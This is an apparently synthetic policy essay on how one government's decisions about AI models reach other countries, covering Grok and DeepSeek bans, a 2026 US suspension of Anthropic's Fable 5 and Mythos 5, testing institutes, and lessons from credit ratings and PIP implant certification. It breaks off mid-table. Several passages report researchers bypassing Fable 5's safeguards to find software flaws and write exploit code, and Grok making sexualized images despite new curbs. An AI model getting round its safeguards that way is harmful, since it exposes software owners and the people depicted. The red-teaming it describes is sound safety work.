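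xAI made some changes to Grok before any country had blocked it. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, although people could still make pictures for free in the separate Grok app, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. X announced further technical measures on 14 January. By then it faced two blocks, a British investigation and complaints from several other governments, so it's hard to say how much the blocks contributed to this decision.

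The three governments then restored access, largely on the basis of assurances from X and xAI. Malaysia's regulator lifted its block after X confirmed at a meeting on 21 January that it had put the required safety measures in place, according to Wong (2026) in *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*. Indonesia accepted a letter from X setting out plans to strengthen safeguards and restrict some features. The ministry said it would keep checking whether X was following through and would block Grok again if it was not, ANTARA reported in *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

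On 22 January Malaysia's minister told Parliament that people could no longer misuse Grok to make sexually explicit images. Less than two weeks later, Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test in which nine reporters tried to get such images from the chatbot. Grok still made some, even when the reporters warned that the people shown had not consented. Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer, as Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted. The minister may still have been right about Malaysia, because X had promised extra restrictions where such images are illegal. But if the safeguards were weaker than the companies claimed, all three governments may have lifted their blocks too early because they trusted the same assurances.

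### Did the bans reduce use?

The Grok blocks were easy to avoid. In Malaysia and the Philippines, the authorities had internet providers cut off access, which does not stop people whose connection runs through another country. The Philippine block covered Grok's own website and app. BitPinas reported that Grok was still available on X, though some people using X's mobile app got connection errors. The blocks also did little for victims whose abusers lived elsewhere, since a user in a country with no block could still alter a photo of a woman in Manila.

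DeepSeek's growth may be weaker evidence that bans fail than it first appears. Christakis and Raj report that downloads of its models rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, and conclude that regulators had "no discernible effect" on its global trajectory. The figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary of the centre's findings, puts the rise at "nearly 1,000%" since January 2025. NIST published the summary on 30 September 2025, so the period was closer to eight months than nine.

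A 960% rise means downloads reached 10.6 times their starting level, which was probably low. R1 came out on 20 January and made DeepSeek famous within days. If the count starts before the launch, it includes the jump the launch caused, most of which Italy could not have prevented by acting on 30 January.

The figure also counts only downloads of DeepSeek's models from platforms where developers share them, and most of the bans did not cover these downloads. Italy's order concerned the data that DeepSeek collected through its app and website, whereas a developer in Milan who runs a downloaded model on a local server sends no prompts to China. India's technology minister proposed running DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to avoid the privacy problem, although the finance ministry had told its staff not to use AI chatbots. So downloads could have risen tenfold even if every Italian had stopped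 using the app.

Microsoft researchers, cited by Christakis and Raj, estimated DeepSeek's share of the AI market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and 18% in Ethiopia, but found low use in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute part of this difference to regulation. But people in North America and Europe also had plenty of other chatbots, while sanctions or other restrictions kept American services out of Belarus, Russia and Cuba. DeepSeek was also free, which mattered in poorer countries, and it came preinstalled on Chinese phones in some regions. Its share in Europe might therefore have been low even without bans.

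A better test would compare Italy with similar countries that did not block DeepSeek, before and after 30 January 2025. The data could come from RAND (2026), which tracked visits to American and Chinese chatbot websites in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025. The comparison would have to account for DeepSeek removing its app from Italian stores before the order, which may have sent some people to the website instead.

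## What happens when one government's decision takes effect everywhere?

Italy's ban on DeepSeek applied only in Italy. In June 2026, a US government order led to the withdrawal of two AI models from every country at once, because the company that ran them was American. No other government took part in the decision, and none could have kept the models available.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

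The dispute began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, announced in April. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order about such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to set up classified tests of hacking ability, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government. All of this was voluntary,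 and the order stated that nothing in this part of it authorised a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

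Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

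The order rested on export control law, which mostly governs goods, software and technical information that leave the country. To apply it here, the department had to treat a foreigner's remote use of a model as an export. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department often sends American companies private letters restricting chip sales to particular buyers in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner.

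On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners, all American, use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed off. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

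Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only for American organisations. By 8 July the administration had also cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

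### Why this was not copying

The American decision took effect in other countries without their governments copying it, because they had no decision to make. Anthropic keeps its models on its own computers, and customers use them over the internet. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that only access to the model crosses the border. Washington controlled supply because it could order the company to end that access.

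The EU's experience shows how little say other governments had. European Commission officials were due to visit San Francisco in late May to ask for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, but the EU lost it within days because of the directive, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commission had not found Fable 5 unsafe. It responded to the directive by studying the practical consequences and saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026).

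The British case is even further from herding. The UK's institute had tested Fable 5 itself, and one of its researchers announced on 9 June that the team had got past some of the model's safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Britain had evidence of a weakness before the American order, but its government did not withdraw the model.

One government's control of supply is harder for others to resist than herding. A government that trusts its own evidence can decide differently from the governments around it, but no foreign regulator could have restored Fable 5, however good its evidence. But one government's change of mind was enough to end the suspension everywhere after 19 days, whereas authorities that have copied a decision each have to undo it separately.

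It is hard to say whether the suspension was a wrong refusal. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong interest in showing this, and the department has not published its side. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services.

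That worry doesn't explain why the order covered allies. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. On paper, an American cybercriminal could keep using Fable 5, while a French engineer defending a power grid could not.

### Who checks a model that Washington has cleared?

When the United States lifted its controls, other governments appear to have let Fable 5 back in without reviewing it first. Most countries have no procedure for approving a general-purpose model, so a model is legal there unless someone acts against it. An American clearance can therefore take effect abroad much as the American ban did, without any authority there adopting it, so neither was quite herding.

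Three jurisdictions could do more than wait, but only the United States has substantial testing capacity, legal power and assured access to the models.

| | Who tests | Legal power over a model | Access to new American models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAISI and national security agencies | Export controls, as used in June | Agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
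| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff | None, because developers take part voluntarily | Usually before release, but not for Mythos 5.1 |
| European Union | AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff in the summer, and the cybersecurity agency ENISA | Since August, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict them and fine providers | ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not Mythos 5.1 |

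The UK has the most experience of testing models without any power to act on the results. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and priority access to large public computers. In April it published an evaluation of an early version of Mythos, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, which it did in three of ten attempts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If he is right, the UK government is better able to test the models than the US government, which controls them.

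That capacity is of little use if the institute can't get the model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the British testers, although comparable American organisations had received it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet only weeks earlier the UK had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The official's claim and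 the ITPro report could both be true if American officials had finished testing Astra first.

The UK institute can still make its own judgment, and find what the Americans missed, if it gets a model after them but well before the public. But if the developer releases the model as soon as the American review ends, people will already be using it when the British results arrive. The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before news of the request came out. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists these among the models affected.

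On 12 October the UK announced that it would keep its early access after all. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was very confident of this, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In September, Keegan McBride of the think tank the Tony Blair Institute had argued that no serious British strategy could count on the UK's testing institute for more than another two years. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign institutes that depend on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

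The EU has the reverse problem, because it has legal power but little access. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until August, so the Commission could not have ordered Fable 5 off the market in June. It can now, but the power to restrict a model in Europe does not help much with one that only American organisations can use. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks and about ten weeks after the controls ended. By then Anthropic had released the next version.

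Japan and Singapore also have AI safety institutes, but neither seems to have announced its own decision on Fable 5. The governments that Schwab and colleagues studied mostly build capacity to observe AI models, if they deal with the models themselves at all. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, deepened its partnership with Australia's institute in May, and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. If those countries come to rely on British test results, a refusal in Washington could leave them without evidence too.

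### Should the host country decide?

The best argument for American control is that the United States can learn more about these models than anyone else, and sooner. The five companies with testing agreements include the leading American developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government more early access, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power for the testers' research, and advance copies of Anthropic's reports on misuse. American officials can also combine what they find with secret intelligence about who might attack whom. Few other governments could match this combination of access and intelligence.

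The United States can also act quickly. It stopped Fable 5 three days after launch, and the order took effect at once. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, ten separate national reviews would have taken far too long. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

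But the suspension is a weak example of the first advantage. American officials had helped to test Fable 5 before its release, but they acted on information from Amazon. Good access also doesn't show how a model will affect people in other countries. The White House wants to review models first so that it can secure American systems. That is a reasonable aim for an American government, but it doesn't give anyone the task of checking a Brazilian bank's systems.

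Many critics object most to the lack of rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse a voluntary request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In August officials began deciding which organisations could have early access to the two companies' most advanced models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, though the White House still called participation voluntary.

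Critics also point to the reversals. Chatham House calls the policy volatile and says that keeping models from foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis. The June reversal, though, was how a regulator should correct itself, because the government changed its mind after Anthropic had added a safeguard and CAISI had tested it. The change in October followed lobbying by a British minister and a summit of ministers and technology executives, with no public sign that new evidence about any model played a part.

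It is harder to judge whether politics influenced the June order. Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", as Fortune (2026) recalled, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk during a dispute over military uses of Claude. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about hacking more widely. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* quotes a source who said the administration considered that model "on par" with Mythos. But the government did not treat the two companies equally, since it sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic a legal order after its launch. Whatever the motive, other countries bear the consequences, and they have no vote in American elections and no obvious way to appeal.

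### Tests that other governments can't see

Other governments can see what Washington decides but little of its evidence, as in the cascade model, and this is partly by design. The hacking tests are classified, and in September the administration had not published its framework for testing models, a month after finalising it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In the autumn it declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an earlier agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

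A foreign government that learns only that a model passed can't tell how strong the evidence is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network, and that a model with this ability succeeds in 30% of attempts, as Mythos did in the British test. A capable model will fail three attempts in a row about 34% of the time, so after three failures there is still about a 26% chance that the model is capable. After ten failures the chance is under 3%, but both results could be made public as the same one-word clearance.

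Test results also depend on how much computing power the model is given. In July the UK institute warned that tests using little of it can understate what a model can do, because the model may succeed with more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises the institute's advice that people should always read a result alongside the amount of computing power used. Without that information, another government can't tell whether the American testers found no danger or stopped looking too early.

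It is also easy to misunderstand what the test covers. The June order provides for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model could pass them and still give bad medical advice in Portuguese or help someone make a pathogen. A health ministry that took the clearance as general proof of safety would be relying on it for risks the tests did not cover.

If the government published the exact tasks in such a test, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses to look for. But testers can describe their method without revealing the tasks. The British evaluation of Mythos reported the length of the simulated attack, the number of attempts and the number of successes, which is enough for another authority to judge how strong the evidence is.

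### Models that Washington can't withdraw

American control depends on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download and run a copy. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain such a model after its release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the US review covers only closed models, whose developers don't publish the parameters. The review therefore excludes open models from both American and Chinese companies.

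Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. So during the suspension, an attacker who wanted what the Amazon researchers had obtained could have used Kimi instead. Kimi's success on that task does not mean it could match everything Mythos 5 could do, and the order may still have kept more dangerous abilities out of reach.

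Restrictions on American models also give foreign customers a reason to switch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. French politicians called for faster support for Mistral. A country that switched to such models would be less exposed to a decision in Washington, but if it used them through a company's servers in China or France, the government there could cut it off in the same way.

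Open weights also let any government with enough skill and computing power test a model without asking permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. But nobody can recall the copies. If a regulator in Nairobi found a dangerous flaw in a downloaded Chinese model, it could warn people and ban the model's use in Kenya, but neither the regulator nor the Chinese government could switch the model off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

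## What happened when regulators relied on credit ratings and private certificates?

A government that can't judge a product itself can rely on another government's judgment or a private company's. Long before AI, regulators relied on companies on a large scale, using credit ratings in finance and safety certificates for products. As in regulatory herding, many regulators' decisions depended on one assessment, so a wrong assessment could do harm in dozens of countries. The practice is not strictly regulatory herding, because the company is not an authority.

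### How ratings became part of the law

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, through BBB to the grades investors call junk. Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, account for over 90% of outstanding ratings in the United States.

Ratings became an established part of US financial rules in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, began designating certain rating agencies as nationally recognised. Financial institutions could then satisfy some rules by holding securities that a recognised agency had rated highly (Soroushian, 2016, *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*).

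The rules on bank capital made ratings even more important. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Basel rules, international standards that national regulators write into their own law, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset for risk. A bank with $100 million of assets at a weight of 100% needs $8 million of capital, but at a weight of 20% it needs only $1.6 million. Under Basel II, the version from the mid-2000s, regulators set many of the weights according to the ratings that agencies gave, so a bank needed less capital for a AAA security than for one with a low rating. Before that, in 2002, US regulators had cut the capital that banks needed for highly rated commercial mortgage securities.

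The agencies earned their fees from the companies whose securities they rated. Those fees approached $5 billion in 2006, according to Brookings. A Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee found that the three largest agencies doubled their annual revenue between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating complex securities. Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, had said in 1995 that once governments use ratings in regulation, companies are buying "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government".

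Research that Soroushian reviews supports McGuire. When the SEC recognised another agency, DBRS, in 2003, securities rose in value if DBRS had rated them more generously than its competitors and the higher rating now reduced regulatory requirements. Investors therefore seem to have been paying for the legal effect of the rating. After the 2002 cut in capital requirements for commercial mortgage securities, the agencies upgraded these securities much faster than comparable residential ones, which had no such cut. A third study found that rating standards for riskier mortgage securities declined from early 2005 to mid-2007.

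### How one error reached banks, funds and insurers

Banks made mortgage securities by pooling thousands of home loans and selling investors slices of the repayments. Owners of the top slice were paid first, and owners of the bottom slice took the first losses. Slices rated BBB or A were hard to sell, so banks bundled them from many pools into new securities called CDOs and sliced those in turn. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, the rating agencies rated most of the new slices AAA even though the slices behind them had lower ratings.

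Whether a top slice deserved its AAA rating depended on how likely the loans were to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds ten BBB slices, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its own top slice loses money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, this happens about 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the whole country. Each BBB slice has a 41% chance of failing if they do and a 1% chance if they don't. Each still fails 5% of the time overall, but the top slice now loses money about 6.4% of the time, more than 60 times as often as before. An agency could therefore have estimated the risk of every BBB slice correctly and still have badly underestimated the risk of the CDO's top slice.

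By early 2007 it was clear that mortgage defaults would be more widespread than the agencies' models had predicted, and in July the agencies began downgrading securities in large numbers. Moody's had rated $4.7 trillion of residential mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 slices of all kinds of pooled debt that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

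Banks, funds and insurers had all trusted the same ratings. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The downgrades therefore hit all these institutions at once, and holders rushed to sell. Investors also pulled out of short-term debt backed by such securities, a market where money market funds were major buyers.

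The insurers were also linked to the banks because a bank needed relatively little capital against a security that a AAA-rated insurer had guaranteed. By the end of 2007 the insurance group AIG had sold $379 billion of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, to give financial institutions what it called "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation". When the mortgage securities collapsed, the agencies downgraded AIG and the specialist bond insurers too. Banks that had bought insurance in case the ratings on their securities were wrong were relying on the insurers' ratings, which had been too high for much the same reason.

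Regulators, like the companies they supervised, had assumed that AAA securities would stay easy to sell. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, told the Commission that many regulators, including her own agency, had done so and that "such reliance was mistaken."

The ratings may have been less wrong than the downgrades suggest. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked what residential mortgage securities paid through 2013. The AAA securities had lost only 2.3% on average by then. But these were the original securities, and the CDOs that banks made from lower-rated slices were more exposed to a nationwide fall in house prices.

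A downgrade can hurt a security's owner even if the security eventually pays out. If a bank holds $10 billion of securities at a 20% risk weight, it needs $160 million of capital. If a downgrade moves them to a 100% weight, it needs $800 million, and it has to raise the other $640 million or sell assets. Hundreds of banks under the same rule have to do this in the same month, when few investors want to buy. The capital rules could turn a modest error in the ratings into a larger loss.

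The Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies", but it also blamed excessive borrowing, poor management and regulators who had ample power and chose not to use it. Better ratings might therefore have prevented the worst losses on CDOs and still left banks unsafe if they had borrowed 30 or 40 times their capital.

### Did the reform reduce reliance on ratings?

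In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to remove credit ratings from the law. Section 939A gave each federal agency a year to find every rule that referred to ratings, and required it to replace those references with other standards of creditworthiness (Federal Reserve, *Report on Credit Ratings*, 2011). The SEC took the final step in removing ratings from its own rules in June 2023, almost thirteen years later (SEC, 2023).

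Soroushian describes three kinds of replacement for ratings, all with problems. Many rules now define what counts as a creditworthy security and leave the bank or fund to show that its securities qualify, though it can still use ratings if it justifies doing so. This restores some independent judgment, but banks and funds have a strong incentive to overstate the quality of what they own. The definitions are also much coarser than ratings. Basel II put corporate bonds into four risk classes, while the US version of Basel III has only one, so a bank gets no regulatory benefit from choosing a safer corporate bond.

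For pooled debt, regulators gave banks a formula that sets the capital requirement based on the type of loans in the pool, the slice's position in the order of losses and the share of loans more than 90 days overdue. Nobody pays for a better grade with this formula, but any error in it affects every bank that uses it. It also raises the requirement only after borrowers have missed payments, although it could have used earlier warning signs such as local unemployment.

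In other cases regulators replaced the rating agencies with a different outsider. For debts of foreign governments, US bank regulators used the OECD's country risk classifications, although the OECD warns that these do not measure the risk that a government will default. State insurance regulators, who are not bound by section 939A because it covers only federal agencies, hired the investment companies PIMCO and BlackRock to model the losses on mortgage securities. By 2015 BlackRock was doing all of this work. The state regulators pay less attention to ratings and choose the economic scenarios themselves, but an error in BlackRock's model could now affect every insurer they supervise.

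Private investors have used ratings more since the crisis. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* analysed the written rules that limit what bond funds may buy. By 2020, 94% of US funds and 65% of European ones used ratings, and the share that didn't had fallen by almost half in both places since 2010. The paper suggests that funds lack practical alternatives. An investor who hires a fund manager needs a simple way to limit the manager's risk-taking, and ratings provide one whether or not the law mentions them.

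The ratings do not seem to have improved either. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that after the law passed, the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. They think the agencies were protecting their reputations. One danger of punishing assessors for wrong approvals is that they can protect themselves simply by refusing more often.

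Insurance is the clearest case of regulators continuing to rely on ratings. Since 2004 the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, has exempted bonds from its own review if a recognised agency has rated them. It converts the agency's rating directly into the grade that regulators use. Many of these ratings are now private, meaning the agency shows them only to the companies involved in the deal, so outside analysts can't easily check them. Private ratings made up 42% of the filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*.

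In August 2024 the NAIC gave its analysts the power to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. The power was due to take effect in January 2026, but KBRA (2026), a smaller rating agency, reported in June that it had been delayed. By the end of that summer, NAIC minutes described it as operational. There is disagreement over how often the analysts should use it. Fitch has argued that smaller agencies give inflated private ratings, but according to KBRA, Fitch relied on data from an NAIC report that the NAIC had already retracted. Fitch and KBRA compete for the same customers, so neither is neutral.

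### From accreditor to foreign hospital

Certification involves a longer chain of organizations than credit rating. A company that makes a heart monitor, for example, hires a certifier, which examines the product or the factory and issues a certificate. An accreditor has already checked the certifier and formally recognized it as competent to test, audit or certify others, a step called accreditation. A foreign authority then lets hospitals buy the monitor because of the certificate, often without having met anyone from the company, the certifier or the accreditor.

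Under mutual recognition, countries agree to accept one another's certificates. The EU has the strongest form. Each member state designates certifiers, which EU law calls notified bodies, and a product certified by any of them can be sold throughout the EU. Looser agreements between countries may cover only the tests. For example, a European laboratory may test a radio against American rules, so the manufacturer doesn't have to send it to America, but each side keeps its own rules. Accreditors also inspect one another so that certificates from the bodies they approve will be accepted elsewhere.

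Accepting other countries' certificates saves much repeated work, but one lenient certifier can let a bad product into every country. Suppose three countries each have one certifier, and each certifier independently passes 10% of unsafe products. If every country insists on its own certificate, an unsafe product gets into all three 0.1% of the time. If they accept one another's certificates, it gets into all three 10% of the time. If the manufacturer can also try the other certifiers after a refusal, this rises to 27%. EU device law therefore forbids manufacturers from applying to two certifiers at once for the same assessment.

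### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with a European safety certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier it had hired as its notified body. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for use in people. Its implants ruptured more often than other implants.

Estimates of how many women had PIP implants vary. DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017) gives about 300,000 in 65 countries, while FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) gives more than 400,000 in 68 countries. About 47,000 of these women were in the UK, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*.

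TÜV had approved PIP's manufacturing process, not each implant, and it maintained that checking the implants was never its job, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. That was a plausible reading of EU law at the time. But a surgeon in Caracas who saw the certificate would naturally have assumed that someone had checked what was inside the implant.

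PIP also hid the industrial gel. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, the fraud was "undetectable" and French criminal courts treated TÜV as one of its victims. Other inspectors did find problems at the factory. The US Food and Drug Administration sent PIP a warning letter in 2000 about how it made a different type of implant, filled with salt water, and French health inspectors discovered the unauthorised gel in March 2010. Any country relying on the European certificate could have considered the American letter as independent evidence about the manufacturer, although the letter doesn't show that TÜV could have caught the later fraud.

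### Who was liable?

Courts disagreed for years about what TÜV owed to the women.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Frankenthal, Germany | TÜV did not breach its duty of care |
| 2013 | Lower court, France | TÜV liable to women and distributors |
| July 2015 | French appeals court | Overturned the French ruling of 2013 |
| January 2017 | Toulon, France | €3,000 for each of 20,000 women in a separate case |
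| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice | No general duty to inspect devices or make surprise visits |
| October 2018 | France's highest court | Reopened the question of TÜV's liability |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence, France | TÜV liable to more than 13,000 women |
| May 2021 | Paris | TÜV liable to some women, but many claims dismissed |

An appeal against the Frankenthal ruling failed, and Germany's highest civil court then sent questions to the EU Court of Justice, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). The EU court found that certifiers have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but must follow up any evidence of a problem. It left the conditions for compensation to national law, which differs between countries (Taylor Wessing, 2017). A woman's right to compensation when the certificate proved worthless therefore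 depended on where she sued, even though the certificate had been valid across the whole EU.

After the 2018 French ruling, Medical Xpress (2018) quoted a lawyer for about 600 Venezuelan women as saying it would be wrong if victims could not hold the certifier responsible. These patients were asking French judges to decide whether a German company had been careful enough when it certified a French factory.

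In 2021 the judges in Aix-en-Provence found that TÜV had missed a sign of the fraud. PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it was making, a discrepancy the court called "obvious", according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). By comparing the two figures, an auditor could have worked out that many implants contained something else without cutting one open. The court ordered TÜV to pay each woman €3,000, or at least €39 million in all.

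Three months later the Paris court also found TÜV liable, though TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) stresses that it rejected many plaintiffs' claims. A manufacturer's fraud may now be a weaker defence for certifiers. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a French court held the certifier liable because a thorough inspection could have discovered the fraud. The court also thought the certifier owed a duty to patients and distributors as well as to its customer.

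The EU also changed its device law with a 2017 regulation that requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples. This addresses PIP's trick of hiding the gel before visits it knew about. But manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier, and one certificate still covers the whole EU.

### Who will certify AI?

The EU AI Act uses the same kind of notified bodies as the device rules, but most developers of high-risk AI won't need one. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants, for example, can assess its own product. A company that makes a facial recognition system has to hire a notified body unless it has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in a product such as a medical device generally goes through whatever certification that product already needs. The Commission supervises general-purpose models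 directly, and notified bodies don't certify them.

On paper, a notified body for AI has stronger powers than TÜV was required to use with PIP. It examines the company's quality system and technical documents, can demand further tests, and must run its own tests if the company's don't satisfy it. In some cases it can also examine the trained model. Nobody knows yet how thoroughly these bodies will use these powers, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

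The best-known voluntary certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how staff deal with problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from Schellman, an American certifier accredited by the US board ANAB. The certificate showed that Schellman had found Anthropic's management procedures acceptable, but it didn't show that any Claude model was safe. A hospital that took it as proof of a model's safety would be making much the same mistake as the surgeon in Caracas.

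Schwab and colleagues also cover newer schemes outside Europe. Dubai has an AI accreditation scheme, and bills in Kenya and Nigeria would provide for accrediting auditors. In the United States, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

The table compares the main AI schemes with the older cases.

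| Scheme | Who pays the assessor | What the assessor examines | Effect in law |
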